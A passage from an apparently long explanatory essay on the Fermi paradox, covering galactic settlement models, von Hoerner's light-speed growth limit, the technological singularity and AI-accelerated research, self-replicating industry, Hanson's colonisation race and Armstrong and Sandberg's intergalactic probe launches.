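Both the diffusion model and the percolation model treat the stars as fixed. Wright and colleagues argue that this assumption works for about 100,000 years, or for ships much faster than the stars, but fails for slow settlement over long periods. Stars move relative to their neighbours at roughly 30 kilometres a second, or 10⁻⁴ of the speed of light, so a star travels ten light years in 100,000 years. A colony therefore keeps passing new stars even if its ships never improve.

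Wright and colleagues made cautious assumptions to find the longest time that settlement could reasonably take. Ships travel at 10⁻⁴ of light speed, about as fast as our interplanetary probes, and can travel at most 33 light years. Each colony sends out one ship every 10,000 years, and technology never advances. A voyage to a nearby star takes roughly 100,000 years, so a colony launches about ten ships before the first one arrives. During that time, neighbouring stars drift away from the colony and new ones come within reach.

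The colonies spread like one gas mixing into another, with no clear border lasting long. Stars from the Galaxy's halo pass through its disc about ten times faster than disc stars move relative to one another, and they could speed up the spread by giving ships a gravitational push. Wright and colleagues conclude that a civilisation able to settle the nearest stars would populate the whole Galaxy within 100 million to a billion years.

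Reaching every part of the Galaxy would take longer than multiplying the colonies. If their number doubled every 100,000 years, one colony could become a hundred billion in under four million years. The mixing of stars would also break up the barriers in Landis's model, since stars drifting at 10⁻⁴ of light speed could cross a gap 3,000 light years wide in 30 million years.

The assumptions are cautious about speed but not about how long ships and colonies can last. A ship has to keep working for about twenty times as long as people have been writing, then found a colony that survives long enough to build and launch more such ships. If most colonies failed within 10,000 years, slow ships would not be enough.

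Simulations by Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues in 2019 included the motion of stars and the limited lifespans of settlements. In these simulations, settlers could readily fill the Galaxy even with modest ships and infrequent launches. But if settlements die out, the Galaxy can reach a balance in which new colonies replace lost ones while many suitable systems stay empty. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*, an article by a member of the team, presents this as a flaw in Hart's reasoning. Under a fairly wide range of assumptions, our solar system could have many settled neighbours and still have had no visitors in the last million years.

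A simplified calculation shows how such a balance can arise. Suppose that each colony sends one ship every *T* years to a randomly chosen system, that all ships arrive safely, and that a colony lasts *L* years on average. The share of systems with a colony then settles at

*p* = 1 − *T* / *L*

If each colony sends a ship every 100,000 years and lasts 110,000 years, about 9% of suitable systems have a colony. An empty system waits 1.1 million years on average for a ship, so it has a 40% chance of going a million years without one. If colonies last 500,000 years, they occupy 80% of suitable systems, and an empty system's chance of going a million years without a ship falls to about 1 in 3,000. If they last less than 100,000 years, the population dies out. In this simple version, a long absence is likely only when colonies barely replace themselves. Real stars are less thoroughly mixed than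 this version assumes, and clusters of colonies could leave some regions empty for longer.

A gap of a million years is also a very small part of Earth's history. Earlier settlers would have had to leave no trace, or traces that we have not found or recognised. Wright and colleagues find it hard to imagine how we could miss signs of an old colony in the solar system. But settlers might never have thought Earth suitable. The Nautilus article mentions the "Aurora effect", named after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, in which a planet that looks habitable proves unfit for the people who arrive there.

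The gaps and delays in these models make Hart's conclusion less certain, but they do not make settlement impossible. Only the models in which population pressure controls launches give settlement times close to the age of the universe.

### The light-speed growth limit

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner showed why even fast settlement of other stars would not prevent shortages, using an argument he credited to Frank Drake. He imagined a civilisation that had perfect technology, could travel at almost the speed of light and wanted to keep growing.

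The settled region is a sphere of radius *R*. If stars are spread evenly, the number of stars inside, *N*, is proportional to *R*³. Once the civilisation uses all the light of every star it holds, its energy use can grow only as fast as *N* does. For a yearly growth rate *g*, this means

*g* = (1/*N*) d*N*/d*t* = (3/*R*) d*R*/d*t*

so the border has to move at

d*R*/d*t* = *gR* / 3

The required speed increases with the size of the sphere. It reaches the speed of light, *c*, when

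*R* = 3*c* / *g*

Light travels one light year a year, so for growth of 1% a year the limiting radius is 3 / 0.01, or 300 light years. Near the Sun there are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, so a sphere of that radius contains about 450,000 stars. A civilisation that starts with one fully used star will need all of them after ln(450,000) / 0.01 years, or about 1,300 years. After that, it would have to expand faster than light to keep growing by 1% a year. The table gives the limit for other growth rates.

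| Growth per year | Radius at the limit | Stars inside | Time to go from one star to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 light years | 3.6 million | 3,000 years |
| 1% | 300 light years | 450,000 | 1,300 years |
| 2% | 150 light years | 57,000 | 550 years |
| 7% | 43 light years | 1,300 | 100 years |

Von Hoerner used 2%, the growth rate of the world's population at the time, and also got a radius of about 150 light years. He started from one full planet and estimated that the habitable planets inside the sphere would fill up in 500 years. But he mistakenly counted 500,000 stars, which is the sphere's volume in cubic parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years). At the density he gave, the sphere would contain about 30,000 stars and 1,900 habitable planets. These would fill up in about 380 years, which makes his argument slightly stronger.

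Colin McInnes later called the limit the *light cage*. In a 2002 paper that Wright and colleagues discuss, he expected a civilisation that reached it either to collapse or to bring its growth under control. The geometry alone requires only that growth slow down.

Once the border is moving at the speed of light, the growth rate can be no higher than 3*c*/*R*, where *R* is the sphere's radius, and it keeps falling as the sphere expands. At a radius of 10,000 light years, the limit is 0.03% a year. The true figure would be closer to 0.02%, because the Galaxy is a disc only a few thousand light years thick, so the number of stars within reach grows more like the square of the distance than the cube. At 0.03%, energy use takes about 2,300 years to double, compared with 70 years at 1%.

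If the civilisation's wants kept growing by 1% a year after it reached the limit, they would be about 22,000 times as great a thousand years later. In that time, its border could move out from 300 to at most 1,300 light years, which would increase the number of stars about 80-fold. The civilisation would then have enough energy for less than half a per cent of what its members wanted. Foresight Institute's *The Cassandra Prophecy Population Problem* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler making the same point, that expansion into space gives cubic growth, and exponential growth outruns it as easily as it would outrun linear growth.

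Better technology cannot remove the limit. Getting a thousand times as much energy from every star would give a civilisation about 700 more years of growth at 1%. The radius of 3*c*/*g* would stay the same, because it depends only on the speed of light and the growth rate.

Slower ships bring the limit closer. If ships have a top speed of *v*, settlement cannot sustain growth at rate *g* beyond a radius of 3*v*/*g*. Hart's ships, at a tenth of light speed, could support 1% growth only out to 30 light years. That region contains about 450 stars, and a civilisation growing at 1% would need all of them after about 600 years. Wright and colleagues considered slower ships that could still settle the Galaxy, but at 1% growth their limit is 0.03 light years, less than a hundredth of the distance to the nearest star, so they would do almost nothing for a growing economy.

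Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that everyone in the sphere can use the resources at its border. A planet in the middle gets little benefit from a new star 300 light years away. Moving people to the border would be no easier. Von Hoerner noted that humanity was growing by about 200,000 people a day in 1972, so emigration would have had to remove that many every day to keep the population steady. Each settled system would therefore run short of resources long before the civilisation as a whole reached the light-speed limit.

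Expansion can therefore postpone shortage for a growing civilisation, but only slower growth can end it. In the formula, the limiting radius increases as *g* falls, and there is no limit when growth is zero.

Growth may well slow before a civilisation leaves its planet. Von Hoerner reproduced a curve, first published in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, on which the human population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth has instead fallen from 2% a year to less than 1% since von Hoerner wrote. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) repeated his calculations with more than four decades of newer data, because the trends had changed. His forecasts depended on how long human growth would last, but the light-speed limit applies to any civilisation that tries to keep growing at a fixed rate.

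### Settlement without rapid growth

The limit on growth does not stop a civilisation from settling the Galaxy. Going from one star to a hundred billion in Hart's 650,000 years requires the number of settled stars to grow by an average of 0.004% a year, or 0.0000025% if settlement takes a billion years. A civilisation could keep population and energy use steady on every planet and still found new colonies at either rate.

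The sustainability solution is the proposal that we see no galactic civilisations because fast growth cannot last. Wright and colleagues reply that this confuses growth within a civilisation with the spread of colonies. Their own model requires each colony to launch only one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason. A stable society might even be better at settling the Galaxy, because it would survive to launch more ships.

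They also doubt that shortage would be the main reason to go. A colony ship could carry too few people to relieve a crowded planet, and most of those who left to escape the crowding would spend the rest of their lives on board. Small groups of Europeans began settling the Americas and Australia for social and political reasons once they had ships that could cross the ocean, not because Europe had run out of food or space. The comparison has limits, since those settlers took only months to reach land that had air, water, food and often people already living there. But it shows that a society can found colonies without needing them to solve a shortage at home.

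A civilisation that has all it wants has no need to travel for more resources, which the growth calculation shows was a poor reason anyway. It could still send ships out of curiosity, for safety or because a small group wanted to leave. Abundance can explain why nobody has settled the Galaxy only if it also removes all these reasons for as long as the civilisation is able to travel.

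## From 1993: the singularity and whether it amounts to maturity

In Wright and colleagues' settlement model, ships take about 100,000 years to reach a nearby star and never improve. People who expect a technological singularity think technology will change much faster than the model assumes. If they are right, a civilisation might acquire most of the technology it will ever have before one of those ships had travelled a hundredth of the way. Whether that would make the civilisation mature depends on where its progress stopped.

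### From Good to Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for the same NASA symposium at which Landis presented his percolation model. Vinge took the central idea from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that someone would probably build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

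Good called this the "last invention" because people could stop inventing after it, though the machines might still have a great deal to discover.

Vinge compared the change to the arrival of human thought. Other animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests each new solution in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, which is often thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds greater than ours to bring a similar increase in speed, so that developments once thought to be a million years away would probably happen within a century. He called this a singularity because our existing models of the world would stop working after it, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

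Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Computer hardware might become so complex that nobody could automate its design, and its performance would then level off. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and they would probably see the period as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress. Vinge thus associated the absence of a singularity with something close to the contented, settled society that many people imagine after one. In his most hopeful version of the singularity, progress continues and minds keep growing. He thought they would have to, because a mind of fixed capacity that lived for thousands of years would end up repeating itself.

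The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea to the whole universe in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted a singularity in 2045 and expected people to merge with their machines. He expected the singularity to lead to the last of his six epochs of history, in which intelligence spreads from Earth to the stars and turns the matter and energy it reaches into computers, until the universe "wakes up". He thought any civilisation far ahead of ours would have expanded in the same way, and took the lack of any sign of one as evidence that we are probably the first.

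### When an equation predicts infinity

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Exponential growth never gets there, because the amount is still finite at any date, however distant. But if the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, the quantity can become infinite at a definite date, which is called a *finite-time singularity*. The simplest equation of this kind is

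d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*¹⁺ᵉ

Here *x* is the size of the quantity compared with its starting size, so it begins at 1. The initial growth rate is *a*, and *e* measures how strongly growth speeds up further growth (it has nothing to do with the *e* of natural logarithms). If *e* is zero, growth is exponential. If *e* is above zero, the solution is

*x* = (1 − *a* · *e* · *t*)^(−1/*e*)

The expression in the first bracket shrinks to zero, and *x* becomes infinite, at the time

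*t* = 1 / (*a* · *e*)

With initial growth of 2% a year and *e* = 0.15, this is 1 / (0.02 × 0.15), or about 333 years. The first doubling takes 33 years, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 333 years. For the first century, the curve looks much like ordinary exponential growth.

| Years from the start | Steady growth of 2% | Accelerating growth, *e* = 0.15 |
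|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 times | 11 times |
| 200 | 50 times | 450 times |
| 300 | 400 times | 4.6 million times |
| 330 | 700 times | 22 trillion times |

If *x* is humanity's energy use, it would match the Sun's whole output after 330 years of accelerating growth, compared with about 1,550 years at a steady 2% a year. Three years later, humanity would need the output of five million Suns, yet even light takes more than four years to reach us from the nearest star. The equation would have failed by then, four months before it predicts infinite energy use.

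When an equation predicts that a quantity will become infinite on a certain date, growth must therefore depart from the equation before then. Real growth uses energy, materials and time, which the equation leaves out because they made little difference when the quantity was small. Von Hoerner reproduced one such curve, on which the human population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth began to slow around 1970, more than fifty years earlier.

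The equation can include a ceiling, *K*, the largest size that resources or physics allow:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*¹⁺ᵉ · (1 − *x*/*K*)

Now *x* levels off at *K* instead of becoming infinite. While *x* is far below the ceiling, the last bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks the same as before. Someone who measured a civilisation's growth at that stage could work out *a* and *e* but would learn almost nothing about *K*, so they couldn't tell whether its progress would stop at a hundred times its present level or a trillion times.

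Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil predicted a literal infinity. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway" that people could not foresee or control, and Kurzweil said growth would remain finite but become so fast that it would look like a break in history. Wong and Bartlett, by contrast, use "singularity" in its mathematical sense.

AI research could follow either sort of curve. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort on AI software, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the software's quality. If it does, better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. Let *r* be the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the growth equation applies with

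*e* = 1 − 1/*r*

When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. 80,000 Hours reports that past research gives a good chance that *r* is above 1, although it could be lower. The organisation expects the process to run into other limits either way.

### What Bostrom means by maturity

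Bostrom conjectures that a civilisation that never stops doing research will eventually gain every important basic capability, and so reach the ceiling. He calls this the *technological completion conjecture*. He reasons that even a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until a tiny effort is enough. Research priorities would then affect the order in which a civilisation gains capabilities, but not which ones it ends up with. If this is right, two species with completely different histories should end up with much the same abilities, provided both survive and keep doing research.

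He gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued in other fields, perhaps because they always agreed that it was too dangerous. The conjecture does not apply to a civilisation whose research stops.

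A civilisation at the end of this process is technologically mature, meaning that its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom expects that it could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign its own biology, copy brains into computers and create superintelligent minds. The machine that starts Good's intelligence explosion would therefore be one of several technologies such a civilisation could build.

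The definition is hard to apply because nobody knows the maximum. A civilisation that had discovered nothing important for ten thousand years might be mature, or it might have reached a difficult stretch and stopped too soon. Its own members might not be able to tell which, and distant astronomers would have even less evidence.

Maturity in this sense also does not make a civilisation wise or stable. Bostrom divides the disasters that could ruin humanity's future into four classes, and in two of them humanity reaches technological maturity. In "flawed realization", it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and cannot be put right. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them for ever.

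Good suggested a rule that might restrain powerful minds, which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge thought it a wonderful idea, but most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain. A civilisation might have a reason to follow the rule if it suspected that a stronger one was watching. If it felt sure it was the strongest, it would need to care about others for their own sake, which engineering ability does not guarantee.

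### Whether fast progress reaches the ceiling

Speed alone may not bring a civilisation to maturity. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and clearly doubted it. A civilisation of very fast minds might likewise quickly make every discovery it can and still fall well short of what is possible. Bostrom includes such a plateau among his disasters, and mentions a stable world government that blocks further change as one possible cause.

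A species could reach maturity through slow progress, without a singularity. Suppose that maturity requires 10,000 years of research at humanity's present pace, and that some species works a hundred times more slowly. It would need a million years, which is only a ten-thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Many Earth-like planets are well over a billion years older than ours, so a species on one of them could have reached maturity long ago.

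The best argument for treating a singularity and maturity as the same thing is that the difference between how fast a civilisation advances and how advanced it is hardly matters in practice. If there is a limited amount to discover, faster research will finish sooner. Fitting Vinge's million years of developments into one century would take research 10,000 times as fast, and at that speed automated researchers might find nearly everything important soon after they started work. An astronomer who observed a million-year-old civilisation would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it during that century. In practice, "after the singularity" and "mature" would then describe the same civilisations.

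There is already some evidence of faster research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI companies are also competing for scarce chips, electricity and data centre sites. Better software can spread to every chip a company owns within days, but new chip factories and power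 stations take years to build, so a civilisation's software could improve very quickly while most of its physical technology stayed much the same.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the pace. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, they also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, human or automated labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so speeding up labour alone speeds up discovery only by the square root:

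speed-up in discovery = √(speed-up in labour)

Better software is only one source of progress, since models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires software research to go perhaps two to three times as fast, which requires labour to go four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is that labour must go about ten times as fast. She adds that if each acceleration keeps causing more, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

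The same square root makes Vinge's century much harder to achieve. To make discoveries 10,000 times as fast without faster experiments, researchers would have to work 100 million times as fast. Simulations could replace some experiments, but others must take as long as the processes they study. A study of how animals age takes about as long as the animals live, and a probe sent to a star ten light years away would take at least twenty years to report back.

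But these obstacles mostly cause delays, which matter little on an astronomical timescale. If Vinge's century became 100,000 years, a civilisation could still spend nine-tenths of its first million years after the singularity at or near the ceiling. The more serious problem is that research may stop, because the civilisation collapses, loses interest or forbids it, or because the remaining discoveries are too difficult even for superintelligent minds. A singularity makes early maturity likely only if a civilisation avoids all of these problems. A singularity could also cause some of them, so an old civilisation that has been through one may be mature, stuck below the ceiling or gone.

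### Robots that build robots

A civilisation can also know how to do something but lack the equipment. Even with plans for a Dyson swarm, humanity would need far more industry than it has to build one. How quickly a civilisation could turn discoveries into power stations and ships therefore matters as much as how quickly it does research.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), by three researchers at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, describes how AI could speed up its own progress by writing better AI software, designing better chips or building more chips. Software can improve without new machinery, whereas making more chips requires factories, materials and power. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also wrote a 2025 essay about the physical side of the process, which they called an *industrial explosion*, in which robot factories build more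 and better robot factories.

Davidson and Hadshar expected this to happen in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with present physical technology the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate is based partly on organisms that reproduce that quickly, but nobody has built a machine that can make everything it needs to copy itself.

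The physicist Damon Binder has since estimated the doubling time in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He assumed that robots do all the work and that the economy reinvests all its output, then calculated how fast all the industries could grow together. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction time. With only half the output reinvested, it would double every 20 months.

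Today's economy grows much more slowly because it cannot manufacture workers. A second factory is of little use without people to run it, so the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Robots would remove this limit and would be cheap. If a $30,000 robot worked day and night, replacing people paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

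Growth would be slower at first because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. Electricity supply would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. Binder does not expect minerals to stop growth, since mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. A few jobs that only people can do would not stop growth either. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

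The calculation assumes AI that can do any work people can do, which present systems cannot. It also assumes that an economy hundreds of times as large would need the same mix of inputs as the American economy of 2017. Binder argues that better production methods would make growth even faster, but he says his estimate leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials. The yearly doubling is therefore best taken as evidence that machines could copy themselves quickly for a while, because data on past purchases can't show how long that growth could last.

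That might still be long enough to end poverty. According to Binder, giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation, if the people who control the machines choose to do it.

If the doublings continued, the economy would soon reach much harder limits. Suppose that energy use grows in step with output and doubles every year. After 13 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the waste heat would already have made the planet uninhabitable. Industry could move into space, but by year 44 it would need the Sun's whole output. More efficient machines would delay these limits by only one year for each halving of the energy needed per unit of output.

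Within a single human lifetime, a civilisation that reached this point would have all the power a star could supply, and its demand might still be doubling every year. In von Hoerner's formula, the growth rate for yearly doubling is 0.69, so the light-speed growth limit is 3 / 0.69, or 4.3 light years, roughly the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. The civilisation would need a second Sun in the forty-fifth year, but a ship that left for the nearest star that year could not arrive until the forty-ninth.

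## From 1998: races for unclaimed stars and the cost of reaching them

If an empty star system belongs to whoever arrives first, colonists have a reason to hurry. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used economics and natural selection to work out where this could lead. He objected that astronomers had relied on intuition about alien societies, with some expecting life to fill every available space and others expecting advanced civilisations to outgrow expansion. His results imply that colonists at the frontier could have excellent technology and still have nothing to spare.

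### A race without property rights

In the model, a colony ship or "seed" lands at a useful place such as a star system, grows into a colony and later sends out seeds of its own. Let *R* be the resources a colony has gathered when it launches, *C* the cost of each seed and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The number of new colonies it founds is then

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

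Suppose a colony builds 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives, so it founds 100 new colonies. A rival launches sooner, or builds faster seeds that take more resources and break more often, and founds only one new colony. The first colony has more descendants nearby, but the rival's descendants reach each new system sooner. After many generations, the frontier consists of colonies that advance as fast as they can without dying out. This means that *G* is 1, so on average only one of the seeds each frontier colony launches survives to found another.

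Better technology would make the frontier move faster but leave these colonists with no more resources to spare. If seeds took a tenth of the resources, a colony could found ten others instead of one. But colonies that used the saved resources for speed would overtake it, and this would continue until *G* was 1 again.

If the risk per light year is constant, a colony in the race does better to stay while its economy is growing quickly and launch when growth slows, because waiting lets it send many more seeds.

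Hanson compares the wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light. Those who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. A region the wave had crossed could therefore look quiet and full of unused starlight, with a few untouched systems like ours. The model also predicts a distant wall of frontier activity and a local shortage of the materials that support the fastest growth, but astronomers have found neither.

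The result requires that colonies have different goals and are free to pursue them, and that a wave of colonisation travels far enough for selection to work before it meets another wave. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving, as it would have in a mature civilisation, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system.

If claims to star systems were enforceable, a colony could travel slowly to a system it already owned and keep the resources this saved. But such claims would be hard to enforce at the frontier. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead rise roughly exponentially with their lead. A central government would have a better chance of enforcing claims if it controlled launches from the start, while everyone was still within reach. Hanson (2008) therefore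 argued that our descendants' treatment of their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

The model also leaves out slower waves of colonists who wanted to stay and build. They could follow the first wave and use what it left, so the frontier could remain poor while richer societies developed behind it.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what it would take to send machines to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task. These assumptions let them include artificial intelligence and self-copying machines without a detailed design for either.

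Their self-copying machine weighs 30 grams. They point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree, which makes more acorns. As an upper limit, they use a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a 500-tonne machine that would take 500 years to copy itself.

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm built from Mercury. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels convert a third of the sunlight into usable power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. Half the material becomes collectors weighing roughly four kilograms per square metre. At these rates, each square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in a year to build about 130 more square kilometres.

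Processing the material and moving it into orbit takes five years, so the swarm grows in steps at first. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four. The swarm doubles about 55 times in that period, or once every seven months. If it doubled only once a year, as Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, this would take 55 years.

Coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, or similar launchers then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for stopping. If *m*₁ is the mass that has to arrive, the mass at launch, *m*₀, is

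*m*₀ = *m*₁ × exp[artanh(*v*/*c*) / *u*]

Here *v* is the probe's speed, *c* is the speed of light, and *u* is the rocket's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The value of artanh(*v*/*c*) is 0.55 at half the speed of light and rises without limit as *v* approaches *c*. For a fission rocket, *u* is about 0.04, so stopping a 30-gram machine from half the speed of light requires a 31-tonne probe.

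Armstrong and Sandberg rounded the masses up and allowed two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. The last two columns of the table show how long the launches would need the swarm's entire output.

| Speed | Rocket | Launch mass with 30-gram machine | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram machines | Time with 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
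| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

The fusion launch needs the most energy, because each of the 1.5 billion probes carries about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. After losses, the swarm and launchers deliver a sixth of the Sun's output to the probes, so supplying the total takes about six hours. On arrival, each probe would build a new swarm and send copies to the other stars in its galaxy.

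By the same calculation, a civilisation that launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. So if we have had no visitors because expanding civilisations are rare, they must be rare across millions of galaxies.

### The last galaxy within reach

No ship could reach every galaxy, however long it travelled, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, the distances between these groups will, in the long run, double every 12 billion years. He calculates that a beam of light sent today will pass fewer and fewer galaxies every billion years, and will never get beyond those that are now 16.5 billion light years away.

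The sphere inside this border contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. Galaxies with a redshift above about 1.8 are already out of reach. At a redshift of 1.8, expansion has stretched a galaxy's light to 2.8 times its original wavelength. The encyclopedia article *The Expanding Universe* (2025) puts the border at the same redshift.

A ship that keeps up a fixed fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can. At a tenth of light speed, it could reach a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. A probe that coasts doesn't get as far, because expansion slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. The 50% probes in the table can get about four billion light years away, half as far as they would at a constant speed.

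The border moves inwards by about one light year a year, putting roughly three more galaxies out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, while waiting a billion would lose about 20%. After about 150 billion years, our descendants could reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. Ord calculates that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made ships faster by one part in five billion. A civilisation that is alone therefore has little reason to rush, whereas colonists in Hanson's model hurry because they are racing each other.

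This border restricts a growing civilisation more than the light-speed growth limit does, since that limit allows growth to continue at an ever lower rate. Growing from one galaxy to 20 billion similar ones takes about 34 doublings, and after that no journey can add more. These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the border might not exist.

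### Weak points in the launch plan

A large error in the estimated weight of the self-copying machines would not ruin the plan, since launching 500-tonne machines would still take only thousands of years. But the plan requires machines that copy themselves reliably, which none can yet do.

The estimate for slowing down is more sensitive to the assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket could reach 90% of its theoretical efficiency, although they say only that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. Halving the assumed efficiency would raise the launch mass from 31 tonnes to about 9,500 tonnes, because the mass depends exponentially on exhaust speed. The launches would then take nearly six days instead of half an hour, which is still very little time. A magnetic sail that braked against a galaxy's magnetic field might save most of the fuel, but Armstrong and Sandberg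 left such methods out to keep the estimate cautious.

Dust is a greater danger. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. The number of unshielded probes needed for one to arrive is

exp(*d* × *A* × *ρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the area of the probe's front and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies, this gives about 31, but with ten times as much dust it would be roughly 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg say that this much dust would make it hard even to leave the Local Group. Their formula is less pessimistic, since galaxies a tenth as far away would still need only 31 probes each.

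The assumed shape of the probes is harder to accept. Armstrong and Sandberg give them a cross-section of only one square centimetre, but a 35-tonne probe made mostly of uranium would then have to be about 18 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would hit far more dust, so it would need shielding that the calculation leaves out.

Probes can also fail without hitting anything. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal fault every year, only one in 22,000 would still work after ten billion years. Ord suggests self-repair and spare craft. Stopping in galaxies along the way would shorten each flight to millions of years, but the machines would have to copy themselves many more times.

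More generations would give errors more chances to build up and Hanson's selection more time to favour colonists who care only about speed. Direct flights leave as few as two steps between the home civilisation and any colony, so Armstrong and Sandberg expect little such selection and think central control would be easier. *Space races*, a follow-up to their work, points out that the direct-flight plan was not designed for maximum speed, so competition within a civilisation might still lead colonists to choose a different plan.

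### Cheap launches and scarce galaxies

If these estimates are roughly right, a civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have more than enough energy to start expanding. A small group within it might be able to power the launches on its own.

Reducing the resources needed for launches does not remove scarcity as a motive. It does not increase the number of galaxies within reach, and two civilisations cannot each have all of the same galaxy. A civilisation might have all the energy it needs at home and still want to claim galaxies before someone else does.

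Armstrong and Sandberg describe how this could happen even if nobody wanted to use the galaxies. A civilisation might be happy to leave them empty but fear that a rival would use them against it, so it might send "police probes" to hold them. The rival could reason the same way, and each would see the other's defence as an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the safest choice is to go first. Their conclusion assumes that a civilisation cares about dangers that could be billions of years away, and that its own probes will never become a danger to it.

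A civilisation that wanted nothing from other galaxies and feared nobody would stay at home even if launches required no resources. But Hart's objection to explanations based on motive is stronger here, because more groups could leave if launches required fewer resources.

### Expanding bubbles and grabby aliens

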